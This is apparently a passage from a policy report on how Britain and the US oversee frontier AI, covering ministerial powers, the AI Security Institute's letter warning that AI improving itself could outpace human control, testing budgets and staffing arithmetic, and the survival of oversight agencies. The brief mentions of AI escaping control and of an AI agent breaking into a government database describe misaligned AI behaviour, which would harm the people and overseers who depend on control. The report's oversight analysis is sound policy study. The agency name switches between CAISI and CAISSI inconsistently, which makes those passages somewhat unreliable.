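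Narayan has few relevant powers to borrow, and the reorganisation took one of them out of his portfolio. His previous job included online safety, where Parliament has passed a detailed law and Ofcom can fine companies that break it, but the culture department now has that brief. The Investment Security Unit, which examines company takeovers for risks to national security, moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Buyers in sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government in advance, and ministers can block the deal. Narayan is closer to this power than in his old job because he now has a post in the department that runs the unit, but he doesn't head it. The power also covers only who owns a company, not which models it releases.

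His influence over other departments has also become more complicated. In February, when the Government Digital Service was still in his department, he couldn't tell MPs what powers it had to enforce AI standards across government. The service now belongs to a department where he has no post. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that the change replaced a united department with a minister split between two. But the earlier arrangements hadn't given anyone much control over how departments use technology either. Dunlop concedes that the old department at first struggled to influence the others, and that the digital service had struggled to change them when it was in the Cabinet Office.

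Burnham's defence of the Cabinet seat was modest. In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him in Parliament about the report that Anthropic had withheld a model from UK AISI. Burnham said that giving Narayan the seat had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence within government", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Better discussion in Cabinet doesn't compel a company to share a model, but a month later Narayan said that the institute would keep its early access after all, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). His new rank may well have helped when he lobbied for that access, since a foreign government is more likely to listen to a minister who visibly speaks for the prime minister.

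### Promoting AI and overseeing it

The taskforce's published remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. Narayan's portfolio has the same emphasis. He is responsible for AI Growth Zones (areas where the government wants data centres built), support for British AI companies, and increasing AI use in business and the public sector. He is also responsible for the institute that looks for risks from AI.

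This conflict predates the reorganisation. According to the government's page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, his old job combined UK AISI with "AI Opportunities" and "Tech for Growth". But he was also responsible for online safety then, which gave him a second reason to be tough on technology companies.

A mandate to promote AI could weaken oversight even if everyone acts in good faith. A minister can count new data centres and departments that have adopted AI, but can't easily count accidents that didn't happen, so the minister tends to spend more time on growth. The minister also needs developers' cooperation. In 2025 the government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. If the minister later had to ask one of these companies to delay a model's release, the delay might hold up the minister's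 own programme.

Real regulators in other industries have had this problem too. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained for years that its safety rules were too weak, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan replaced the agency with an independent regulator.

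The comparison has limits. Those bodies decided whether a reactor could run, so pressure to promote the industry could lead directly to a bad licensing decision. UK AISI doesn't issue licences, so pressure on it would have to work through smaller decisions, such as which risks the minister asks about and which findings he passes on.

There is also a decent argument for making one minister responsible for both promoting AI and keeping it safe. A minister for AI safety alone might have little standing in a Cabinet that wants growth, and companies might see no reason to engage with them. A minister who wants hospitals to use AI also has a good reason to find out whether it is safe, because one disaster could set adoption back by years. Combining the roles works better when the danger falls on the people using the product than when a model serves its customers very well but is dangerous because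 of what somebody else could do with it.

By the autumn Narayan sounded more worried in public. He said the risks had grown and countries had to build up their defences, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026). The conflict between his two jobs evidently didn't stop him from speaking about danger, but a harder test would be whether he asks a named company to give something up.

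### The letter to the prime minister

UK AISI's access to the top of government was most visible at the end of November 2026. Its two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and he quoted their letter at a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute published it that afternoon at his request as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

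In their letter, the directors wrote that developers were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

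Burnham's response came the same day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he announced:

- a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, to pursue the technology's benefits and keep its dangers in check;
- a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027;
- new international standards, with UK AISI to publish details for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami;
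- a request that AI companies be transparent and responsible, with an offer of independent evaluation by the institute.

Few advisory bodies are quoted by a prime minister within a day. Burnham's office also chose to publicise the letter, which is some evidence against the fear that a government focused on growth would hide bad news. But the passages he and reporters quoted criticise the state of the technology and name no company, which makes them easier to publish than a finding about one developer's product.

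The letter's effect is harder to establish. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the date on the letter, and he had been talking to the institute for days. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and he thought AI tools had probably helped the attackers. He had also promised in October to use the G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards. Governments rarely design a Cabinet committee overnight, so the letter probably supplied the public reasons for decisions already well advanced. The institute's earlier conversations with Burnham may have mattered more, but nobody outside can trace them.

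The committee could be the most useful result. By convention, a Cabinet committee's decision binds every minister as if the whole Cabinet had made it. If UK AISI warned that a new model could attack hospitals, the committee could decide what each department had to do, and the health secretary would have to comply or resign. That would fill much of the gap in Narayan's authority over departments. The announcement didn't specify the committee's members or how often it would meet. Because the committee is responsible for both opportunities and safety, it could easily spend most of its time on opportunities.

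Burnham also used his own authority over departments. He ordered an investigation into the attack and asked Romeo to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government's planned cyber security law was more cautious. It will make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. Days after an attack on one of the largest departments, ministers had promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should also apply to government's own services.

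Burnham asked developers for openness but set no deadline and announced no penalty. The main danger in the letter, AI that builds its successors, would arise inside a company before it released anything. At that stage UK AISI sees only what the company agrees to show, and nothing announced on 30 November changed that.

The four principles that Burnham wants the G20 to adopt would cover some of the missing oversight functions. Developers would tell governments about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. People would also be able to "step in" when AI goes wrong, but the announcement doesn't specify who would have the right to do so, or what would happen to a developer that objected. G20 agreements aren't legally binding. Developers will probably have released several more generations of models by the leaders' summit in November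 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long.

Two days after the letter appeared, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, as Barker reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). The advice was sensible, and it shows what a minister can do immediately just by giving people information. He could help millions of people prepare for an attack, but he had no legal power to make a developer withhold a model that could carry one out.

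Parliament also had trouble getting access to UK AISI, despite the institute's access to the prime minister. In July a House of Commons committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. The committee's chair complained that the institute left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute's department was abolished in July, so confusion may explain more of the delay than reluctance. On 30 November the web page for the institute's letter still listed the institute under the abolished department.

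### Ministers and councils in other countries

France and Canada already had similar AI ministers when Narayan was promoted, according to Sifted. The oldest such post is in the United Arab Emirates, where Omar Al Olama became minister of state for AI in October 2017. He has no AI ministry, and his job has mainly been to promote AI use and attract investment. The state also has a large stake in the industry through a government research institute that built the Falcon models and the state-backed fund MGX, which has invested in OpenAI. There is no widely reported case of Al Olama making a developer delay or change a frontier model for safety reasons.

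G42, an Emirati AI company, cut its ties with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it in 2024. This is the best-known example of an Emirati AI company changing course, and the UAE's AI minister had little to do with it. American officials had been worried that China might get advanced technology through G42. They also controlled exports of the chips G42 needed, which gave them much more leverage than a minister without a department.

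Canada offers a better example of what an AI minister can achieve. Evan Solomon took the post in May 2025 and relies on the innovation department for most of his officials. Like Narayan, he has a strong interest in growth, and he said early on that Canada had overemphasized warnings and regulation. In February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had not told the police when it banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Solomon summoned the company's staff to Ottawa and said publicly that he was disappointed with what they offered. Within days, OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police and to set up a direct contact with them.

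OpenAI clearly changed course after a minister with no power to fine it complained. But other ministers had warned that they would legislate if the company did not act, and the public was angry, so the threat of state action behind the request (the "shadow of hierarchy") was unusually strong. The request was also easy to meet, because telling the police about more of its dangerous users doesn't delay a product. The danger came from one person's use of a chatbot, not from a new ability in a frontier model.

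Japan's AI headquarters, which the prime minister leads, can in principle commit every department, but it has had a milder influence on developers. In January 2026, the Japanese government asked the social network X to improve its safeguards because people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month. By then, Ofcom had opened an investigation in Britain, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so Japan's request was one of several pressures and probably not the strongest. On frontier risk, the most important result of Japan's arrangement so far may be that officials concluded they need penalties.

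South Korea's council, the National AI Strategy Committee, is chaired by the president and concentrates on making the country one of the world's top three in AI. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, the science ministry, not the council, enforces safety duties on developers of the largest models. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

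In February 2025 South Korea's privacy commission, a regulator with legal powers, found problems with how the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled personal data. The commission got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in the country for about two months while the company made changes. None of the ministers or councils in these countries is widely known to have gotten a developer to stop offering a product. The case shows that a regulator can influence a foreign developer, but because it concerned privacy, it is little evidence of what a regulator could do about dangerous capabilities.

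South Korea also tried to give AI more weight in government by making its science minister a deputy prime minister in October 2025. The minister already ran a department and would soon have a law to enforce. Britain, by contrast, gave Narayan a seat in Cabinet but closed the department he came from.

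## How much money and staff the work takes

Unlike Britain's AI Taskforce, the UK's AI Security Institute has a published budget, which it puts at £66 million a year (about $89 million). The US centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund. The loan is spread over two years, so Transformer adds half of it to CAISI's 2026 budget. IFP, a Washington think tank that has costed CAISI's work in detail, does the same.

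Headcounts are harder to compare. DSIT, the former British science department, reported in July that UK AISI had over 100 technical staff (DSIT 2026). Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, but gives no number for CAISSI. About 40 of the EU AI Office's staff work on safety, and the whole office had more than 125 people in 2025. The figures below for Canada, Singapore and South Korea come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned web summary. It is less reliable than the other sources, although its Canadian figure matches the Canadian government's 2024 budget.

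In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted this to $161 million. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers. It would raise the institute's budget to about £106 million a year if spread over three years, or nearly triple the budget if spent in one. Outsiders may struggle to find out the period, because the spending plan that DSIT (2026) sent to Parliament in May had no separate line for the institute and put AI in the same line as broadband and the communications regulator.

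Burnham's office later cited a larger sum, £500 million from the Budget. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), this money is for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Most of it will therefore probably go to bodies other than UK AISI.

| Body | Money per year | One-off or extra money | Staff | Date and source |
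|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million | £120 million, period not stated | Over 100 technical staff | 2026: AI Security Institute, HM Treasury, DSIT |
| CAISSI | $10 million | $10 million loan over two years | Less than a third of UK AISI's | 2026: ABC News, IFP, Transformer |
| EU AI Office, safety staff | Part of the Commission's budget | About €9 million in contracts for outside technical help | About 40 | Contracts: Commission tender, 2025. Staff: 2026 estimate |
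| Canada's institute | C$10 million on average | None known | Not known | C$50 million over five years from 2024: *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| Singapore's institute | S$10 million | None known | Not known | Undated: *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| South Korea's institute | Not known | None known | More than 30 | Undated: *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $995 million | None | About 2,900 | The commission's budget request for fiscal 2025 |

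The nuclear regulator is only a loose comparison for UK AISI, which tests software from a handful of developers and issues no licences. The regulator licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at power stations all year, can shut a plant down, and regulates thousands of hospitals and companies that use radioactive material. Its budget is a better guide to what a government spends when one body does everything from inspection to enforcement.

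IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISSI if it gave the centre the same share of government spending as Britain gives UK AISI. That figure would be a poor target, because testing a model takes the same amount of work whichever government does it.

IFP's other estimates, based on the tasks the administration has given the centre, are $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for one that could do everything. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. The White House's science director has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

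The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would not pay for even the minimal version. According to Transformer's sources, House rules stop a bill from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for this centre. This helps explain why the bill's supporters settled for a figure they considered too low.

### How many testers the releases need

A rough calculation helps to show what these budgets can buy. Its inputs are assumptions:

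- Developers make 20 major releases a year.
- Testers examine each model in three risk areas, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.
- Each area takes ten person-weeks.

The testing takes 20 × 3 × 10 = 600 person-weeks a year. If a tester works 46 weeks a year, the government needs about 13 full-time testers. IFP puts the cost of a technical post, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year, so the testers would cost about $4.6 million a year, which even CAISI could afford.

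Twenty releases a year is a reasonable guess. UK AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone released five in September 2026. The estimate of ten person-weeks per area is much less certain. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check, for example, whether the model failed because a test question was faulty. If each area took 20 person-weeks, the government would need 26 testers.

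The work arrives in bursts, which are harder to staff than the average workload. If government testers get two weeks with a model, as METR did with Mythos 5.1, the 30 person-weeks of work require 15 people at once, and two simultaneous releases require 30 people. Thirty posts would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than CAISSI's annual appropriation.

Tests would often overlap even if developers chose their release dates at random. Two fortnight-long tests overlap if they start less than two weeks apart, which has a probability of about 4/52 for any given pair. The probability that a test overlaps with none of the 19 others is (48/52)^19, or about 22%, so nearly four in five tests would overlap with at least one other. Developers also watch their rivals and may choose similar dates. Under these assumptions, the three launches on 22 September 2026 would have required 45 testers.

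Thirty testers would spend only about 43% of their time on release tests and could use the rest to write new tests and do research. The government would need fewer testers at peak times if it got models earlier. With four weeks for each model instead of two, 15 people could test two models at once. A legal right to longer access would therefore save money on staff. It would also leave time for steps that extra people cannot speed up, such as waiting for a developer to repair its safeguards and then attacking them again.

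### What the example leaves out

Running tests is a fairly small part of the job. IFP's $84 million budget allots $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, and $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards. IFP expects a finished test to last for many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic, because Mythos 5.1 almost always succeeded on Anthropic's Firefox test, so that test can hardly measure whether the next model is better.

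The example also counts only releases, although a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. Suppose five developers each have one such model, and testers examine each model every three months, taking the same 30 person-weeks each time. That adds 600 person-weeks a year and doubles the number of testers needed to 26.

Incidents are harder to plan for. When an AI agent breaks into a government database, the people best able to work out what happened are often the ones who test new models, and developers won't delay the next release until the investigation is finished. Work on standards also takes staff time. When Burnham gave UK AISI its new work on international standards and offered its expertise to other countries, he did not announce extra staff for either task.

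IFP also budgets for computing, at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. That could be too little if testers need to run an agent on a hacking problem for days and repeat the test hundreds of times. UK AISI has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. Its £66 million budget could hardly pay for machines on that scale, so its advantage over CAISSI is probably larger than the difference in their budgets.

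AI could reduce the number of people needed, since models can now write test software and read long records of other models' work. But the best models for this come from the companies the institute is testing. A tester who uses one model to check another from the same developer also has to consider whether both have the same blind spots.

### Pay and recruitment

UK AISI advertised its director's job at £100,000 to £162,500 a year in *Director AISI*, and a technical programme manager's job at £85,000 to £135,000 in *Technical Programme Manager, AISI*. The top of the director's range is about $218,000, while frontier developers have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

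American pay isn't obviously worse. IFP bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more. NIST can pay more through special scientific posts or by hiring outside the normal civil service rules. These exceptions and the 15 higher-paid posts in H.R. 9363 would help recruit a few senior people, but CAISSI's bigger problem is that it can't afford many staff at any salary.

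Both institutes therefore have to attract people with something other than money. The AI Security Institute offers recruits early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power, and freedom from pressure to build products. It also lets them publish, which helps researchers get their next job. CAISI can't offer the same chance to publish, because the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. That decision hid the results and may also have made recruitment harder.

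People move both ways between AI developers and government testers. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety work at CAISI, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. They know where a developer's weaknesses are likely to be. But a tester who hopes to join a developer soon has a reason not to annoy it. A government could require a waiting period before testers take such jobs, but this would put off some of the people it most wants to hire.

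Little public evidence shows how many testers leave for developers, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem is. Departures do more damage in a small unit. If three of 15 testers leave, the unit loses a fifth of its capacity, and the replacements may need months to learn the tests and get security clearance. The government can also take staff from the unit itself, as in the plan, relayed by Reuters, to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

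Secondments can fill gaps quickly. American law allows universities and some non-profits to lend staff to federal agencies, and other agencies can lend staff to CAISI without charge. IFP considers these loans piecemeal and too little to support even the minimal version of the centre. DSIT brought in outside specialists through its Expert Exchange programme and had a new team for recruiting AI experts. A secondee from a university brings knowledge without an obvious conflict of interest. One from a developer would have to stay out of testing that company's models and its rivals' models, and this testing is most of the work.

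### Free computing and model credits

Developers are also starting to provide resources directly. The October package included £100 million of public money for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) notes that the companies' contributions are services, not cash grants.

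If credits are counted at face value, the two developers could provide two-thirds of the lab's resources. The real share is probably smaller, because credits usually cost the issuing company less than their face value and the lab can spend them only on that company's products. A lab that builds its systems around those products will also find it expensive to switch.

The lab won't test frontier models for the government, so the credits don't directly compromise UK AISI. But the AI minister is responsible for the institute and has publicly championed the lab. If he had to ask Anthropic to delay a dangerous model, he would know that the company could reduce its credits or technical support. That could affect how he worded the request even if Anthropic made no threat.

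The United States may take a similar path. IFP wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to support NIST with money from companies, philanthropies and other partners. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships at CAISSI, but Congress would still have to fund the centre's core work. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, the Associated Press reported. That request doesn't show whether the centre is independent or captured, because a company can want a competent tester and also prefer a friendly one to a regulator.

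An overseer can take industry money without becoming dependent on the companies that provide it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies can't withhold the fees when they dislike a decision. AI developers that give testers free credits for model access can decide how much to give and whether to renew it. A compulsory levy on developers would remove that choice. Testers could also pay the ordinary price for model access and use free credits only for extra work they could do without.

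### What present resources can support

UK AISI has enough staff for the second function of oversight, assessing models. In the example, even three simultaneous releases would need 45 testers, fewer than half of its technical staff, although some of the rest have research they can't easily drop. CAISSI could probably test one model properly at a time. Its $10 million appropriation would pay for at most 28 technical posts, with nothing left for computing. Transformer found that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered but none that CAISSI had. This may be because CAISSI has fewer resources, but its results could also have stayed secret.

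Money matters less for the first function, getting information and access. A few people can negotiate agreements or send formal requests, and what they receive depends mostly on the developer's goodwill or legal duties. The EU AI Office can compel developers to answer, but its 40 safety staff must then judge the replies from dozens of companies and prepare any evaluations. The office will probably have to rely on contractors for much of the testing.

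Requiring and enforcing a change would not take many more testers. If half of the 20 releases needed a second check of ten person-weeks, that would add 100 person-weeks, or about two full-time people. A regulator would also need lawyers and investigators. Britain could afford all of them out of the extra £120 million, but they would have no powers to use until Parliament passed a law. The EU already has the powers but needs more people to use them.

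Other bodies bear most of the cost of the fifth function. UK AISI can warn that a model will be able to attack hospitals, but its budget doesn't pay for repairing their computers. The October package included £70 million for a separate centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the United States, that kind of work is largely the job of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs and $707 million, which is about 70 times what CAISI gets in a year. However, the agency's acting director had recently told staff that it planned to hire again.

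## Whether such units survive and stay independent

Money and skilled testers do little good if the next government closes the unit. A testing team needs years to develop its methods and earn the trust of developers' engineers, and a minister can undo that work very quickly. A unit can also stay open but lose its independence, meaning its freedom to report its findings without a politician or a company changing them.

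### How long government bodies last

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) tested the assumption, once common among political scientists, that government bodies almost never close. Of the 175 US federal agencies he listed from 1923, only 27, about 15%, no longer existed in 1973. But he did not count agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so his results made agencies look more durable than they were.

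Later researchers followed bodies from the year they opened. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the federal government's own manual to trace US agencies that opened after 1945. He then fitted a survival model, which estimates how much a feature such as a legal basis raises or lowers an agency's risk of ending in a given year. Three other studies used the same kind of model:

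- Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reworked the American data to find out at what age agencies are most at risk.
- Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied the bodies that President Franklin Roosevelt's government set up in a hurry during the Depression.
- Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, covered British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers.

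| Study | Bodies | Period | How many ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 426 US agencies | Opened 1946–1997 | 251 (59%) by the end of 1997 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 US agencies, leaving out temporary ones | Opened 1946–1997 | 227 (57%) by the end of 1997 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 US New Deal bodies | Opened 1933–1936 | 47 (75%) by the end of 2007 |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | 420 (58%) |

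Greasley and Hanretty counted 420 endings of British agencies over 5,713 agency-years, where one agency open for one year counts as one agency-year. The yearly risk of ending was therefore 420 / 5,713, or about 7.4%. If that risk stayed the same every year, an agency's chance of lasting ten years would be (1 − 420 / 5,713)^10, or roughly 47%.

The same calculation with Lewis's data gives a yearly risk of 3.9% and about a 67% chance of surviving ten years. This doesn't prove that British governments close public bodies faster, because the British study includes many small advisory bodies, which tend to end sooner and which Lewis left out. Lewis also ignored agencies that only changed their name or moved whole to another department.

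Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of being closed also changes with age. It starts low, peaks about five years after the agency opens, and then mostly falls. They argue that this is because politicians take time to learn about an agency. Politicians hear about it mainly when something goes wrong, which is rare, and closing it is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until they have seen enough. UK AISI and the American centre both began in November 2023, so if they follow this pattern, their risk will peak around 2028. An AI tester may be especially vulnerable, because the public will hear about a dangerous model it missed, while many of its successes stay secret.

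### Whether a statute protects a unit

Kaufman found no difference between agencies that Congress created by statute and those that the executive created by itself, but Lewis found that the statutory ones were about half as likely to end in any given year. A president or department head can usually close an agency the executive created with the same kind of order that opened it, but closing a statutory one normally takes a new law. The congressional committees that wrote the original law may also want to defend it.

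Carpenter and Lewis's estimates imply that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated in a given year as agencies created by a department, and about a third as likely as those created by a president's executive order. CAISI was created by a department.

Over a decade or so, the effect of a statute is more modest than a halved yearly risk suggests. In a second article, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis estimated that a statute raised an agency's chance of lasting 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points. Some of that increase could be due to popularity, since Congress may write statutes for agencies it already likes. Lewis controlled for an agency's type of work and the political conditions when it was created, but he had no measure of its support among the people it served.

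Evidence from New Deal bodies casts some doubt on whether a statute helps a unit survive. Those that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the rest, but the legal basis had no statistically significant effect once Boin and colleagues accounted for other features. With only 63 bodies, they could easily have missed a real effect. They also found no clear effect from expiry dates, which is mildly encouraging for H.R. 9363, the House bill that would put the American centre into law for five years.

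A body's function also seems to affect how long it lasts. Lewis's second article estimates that an American regulator had about a 48% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with about 25% for other agencies. In Britain, regulators' yearly risk of closure was about half that of bodies representing consumers or other groups. The evidence that technical expertise protected a body was weaker. Greasley and Hanretty argue that regulators last longer because governments use them to make lasting promises, for example to investors, and closing one makes the promise look worthless. A government has less to lose by closing a unit that only advises and tests. People who want such a unit to have legal powers over developers can therefore argue that the powers would help it last, although nobody has tested this on AI bodies.

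A statute also protects an agency from the president much better than from Congress. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Many Republicans came to resent the office's work on subjects such as health care, which they thought was outside its job. After they won control of Congress, they ended its funding in 1995 without having to repeal the law that had created it.

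### What a change of government does

In Lewis's data on American agencies, an agency's yearly risk of closure rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk also roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because the agency's defenders could not then block its closure.

These effects multiply. If an agency has no statute and the other party holds both the presidency and Congress, its yearly risk would be about 2 × 1.67 × 2, or nearly seven times that of a statutory agency with a friendly president and a divided government. The American AI centre was in that position throughout 2025 and 2026. It survived, which is some evidence that the Trump administration found it useful, though the administration changed its name twice.

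Greasley and Hanretty expected an even bigger effect in Britain, where a new government with a majority can close almost any public body it wants to, but they found an effect close to zero. They suggest that British parties may not design public bodies to serve their own side, or may hold back because the other party would retaliate later. They also suggest, less comfortingly, that the bodies may survive because they adjust to what the new ministers want.

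British executive agencies, which deliver services under closer ministerial control, seem to have fared worse. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers were more likely to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets didn't raise an agency's risk of closure. UK AISI is even closer to ministers because it is a directorate with no separate legal existence. Even so, it has outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party.

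Having a powerful patron may help a unit at first and endanger it later. In one of Boin and colleagues' models, New Deal bodies close to the president were less likely to end than others for a little over four years and more likely to end after that. This result is fragile, because a different measure of closeness put the turning point at about 14 years, and a simpler model found closeness harmful from the start. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the party that had created them, so the danger did not come only from political opponents.

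Delivery units are clearer examples of what happens when a patron leaves. Blair's lasted nine years, until the first government from another party closed it. President Yudhoyono of Indonesia set one up in 2009, and his successor dissolved it in 2014. President Piñera of Chile created one in 2010, and it closed in 2014 when the presidency changed hands. Malaysia's lasted from 2009 to 2017 under a single prime minister. These are well-known cases, not a proper sample, but a life of four to nine years seems common.

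A government can revive a closed unit, as Boris Johnson's did in Britain in 2021. The 11-year gap did limited harm, because hospitals kept recording their waiting times and new staff could use the figures. Even a two-year gap in testing frontier models would do much more harm. The new team would have missed several generations of models, and the former staff would probably be working for the developers.

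### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, on President Biden's orders, to investigate major cyberattacks much as the NTSB investigates plane crashes. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies. The board couldn't issue subpoenas or fine anyone.

The board still criticized Microsoft bluntly in a 2024 report on Chinese hackers who had read senior American officials' email on the company's systems. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and had an inadequate security culture. Microsoft promised to put security ahead of new features. This is a good result for a body without legal powers, although Microsoft also had angry government customers to worry about.

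A small unit can disappear in a general cut even if it has offended no one. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, saying it wanted to end the misuse of resources. This stopped the board's investigation into how Chinese hackers got into American telephone companies. Because the dismissals covered every committee, the board's criticism of Microsoft probably had nothing to do with them.

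Biden's officials had asked Congress in 2023 to make the board permanent and give it subpoena powers, but Congress had not done so. One memo was therefore enough to remove all its members. A statute would have required the department to keep some kind of board, though not necessarily the same members.

### The American centre from 2023 to 2026

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took the job in February 2024 and left a year later, soon after Trump returned to office.

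In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. He also gave it a new mission: to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Much of the testing continued.

Whether the institute survived its renaming depends on what counts as survival. Lewis would probably say it did, because it stayed in NIST and kept much of its work. Greasley and Hanretty think a new name does more damage than this suggests, because outsiders trust a particular body and its record, and have to start judging again when that body changes.

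The centre then went through two directors in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Her sources said the department picked his replacement while he was still completing the formalities of joining.

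If the Post was right, the White House may have had a defensible reason to veto the director, a former Anthropic researcher who would have been judging Anthropic's models. But it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic instead. Vetoing him after his appointment showed the remaining staff how closely the White House was watching.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). He looked like a safe choice for this administration, but he resigned in July after three months (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) while still running the whole of NIST as its director.

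During Fall's short tenure, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. The centre was renamed CAISSI, its third name in three years, apparently around the end of September, when Trump was promoting "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017, uses his term as its title and was last changed on 30 September.

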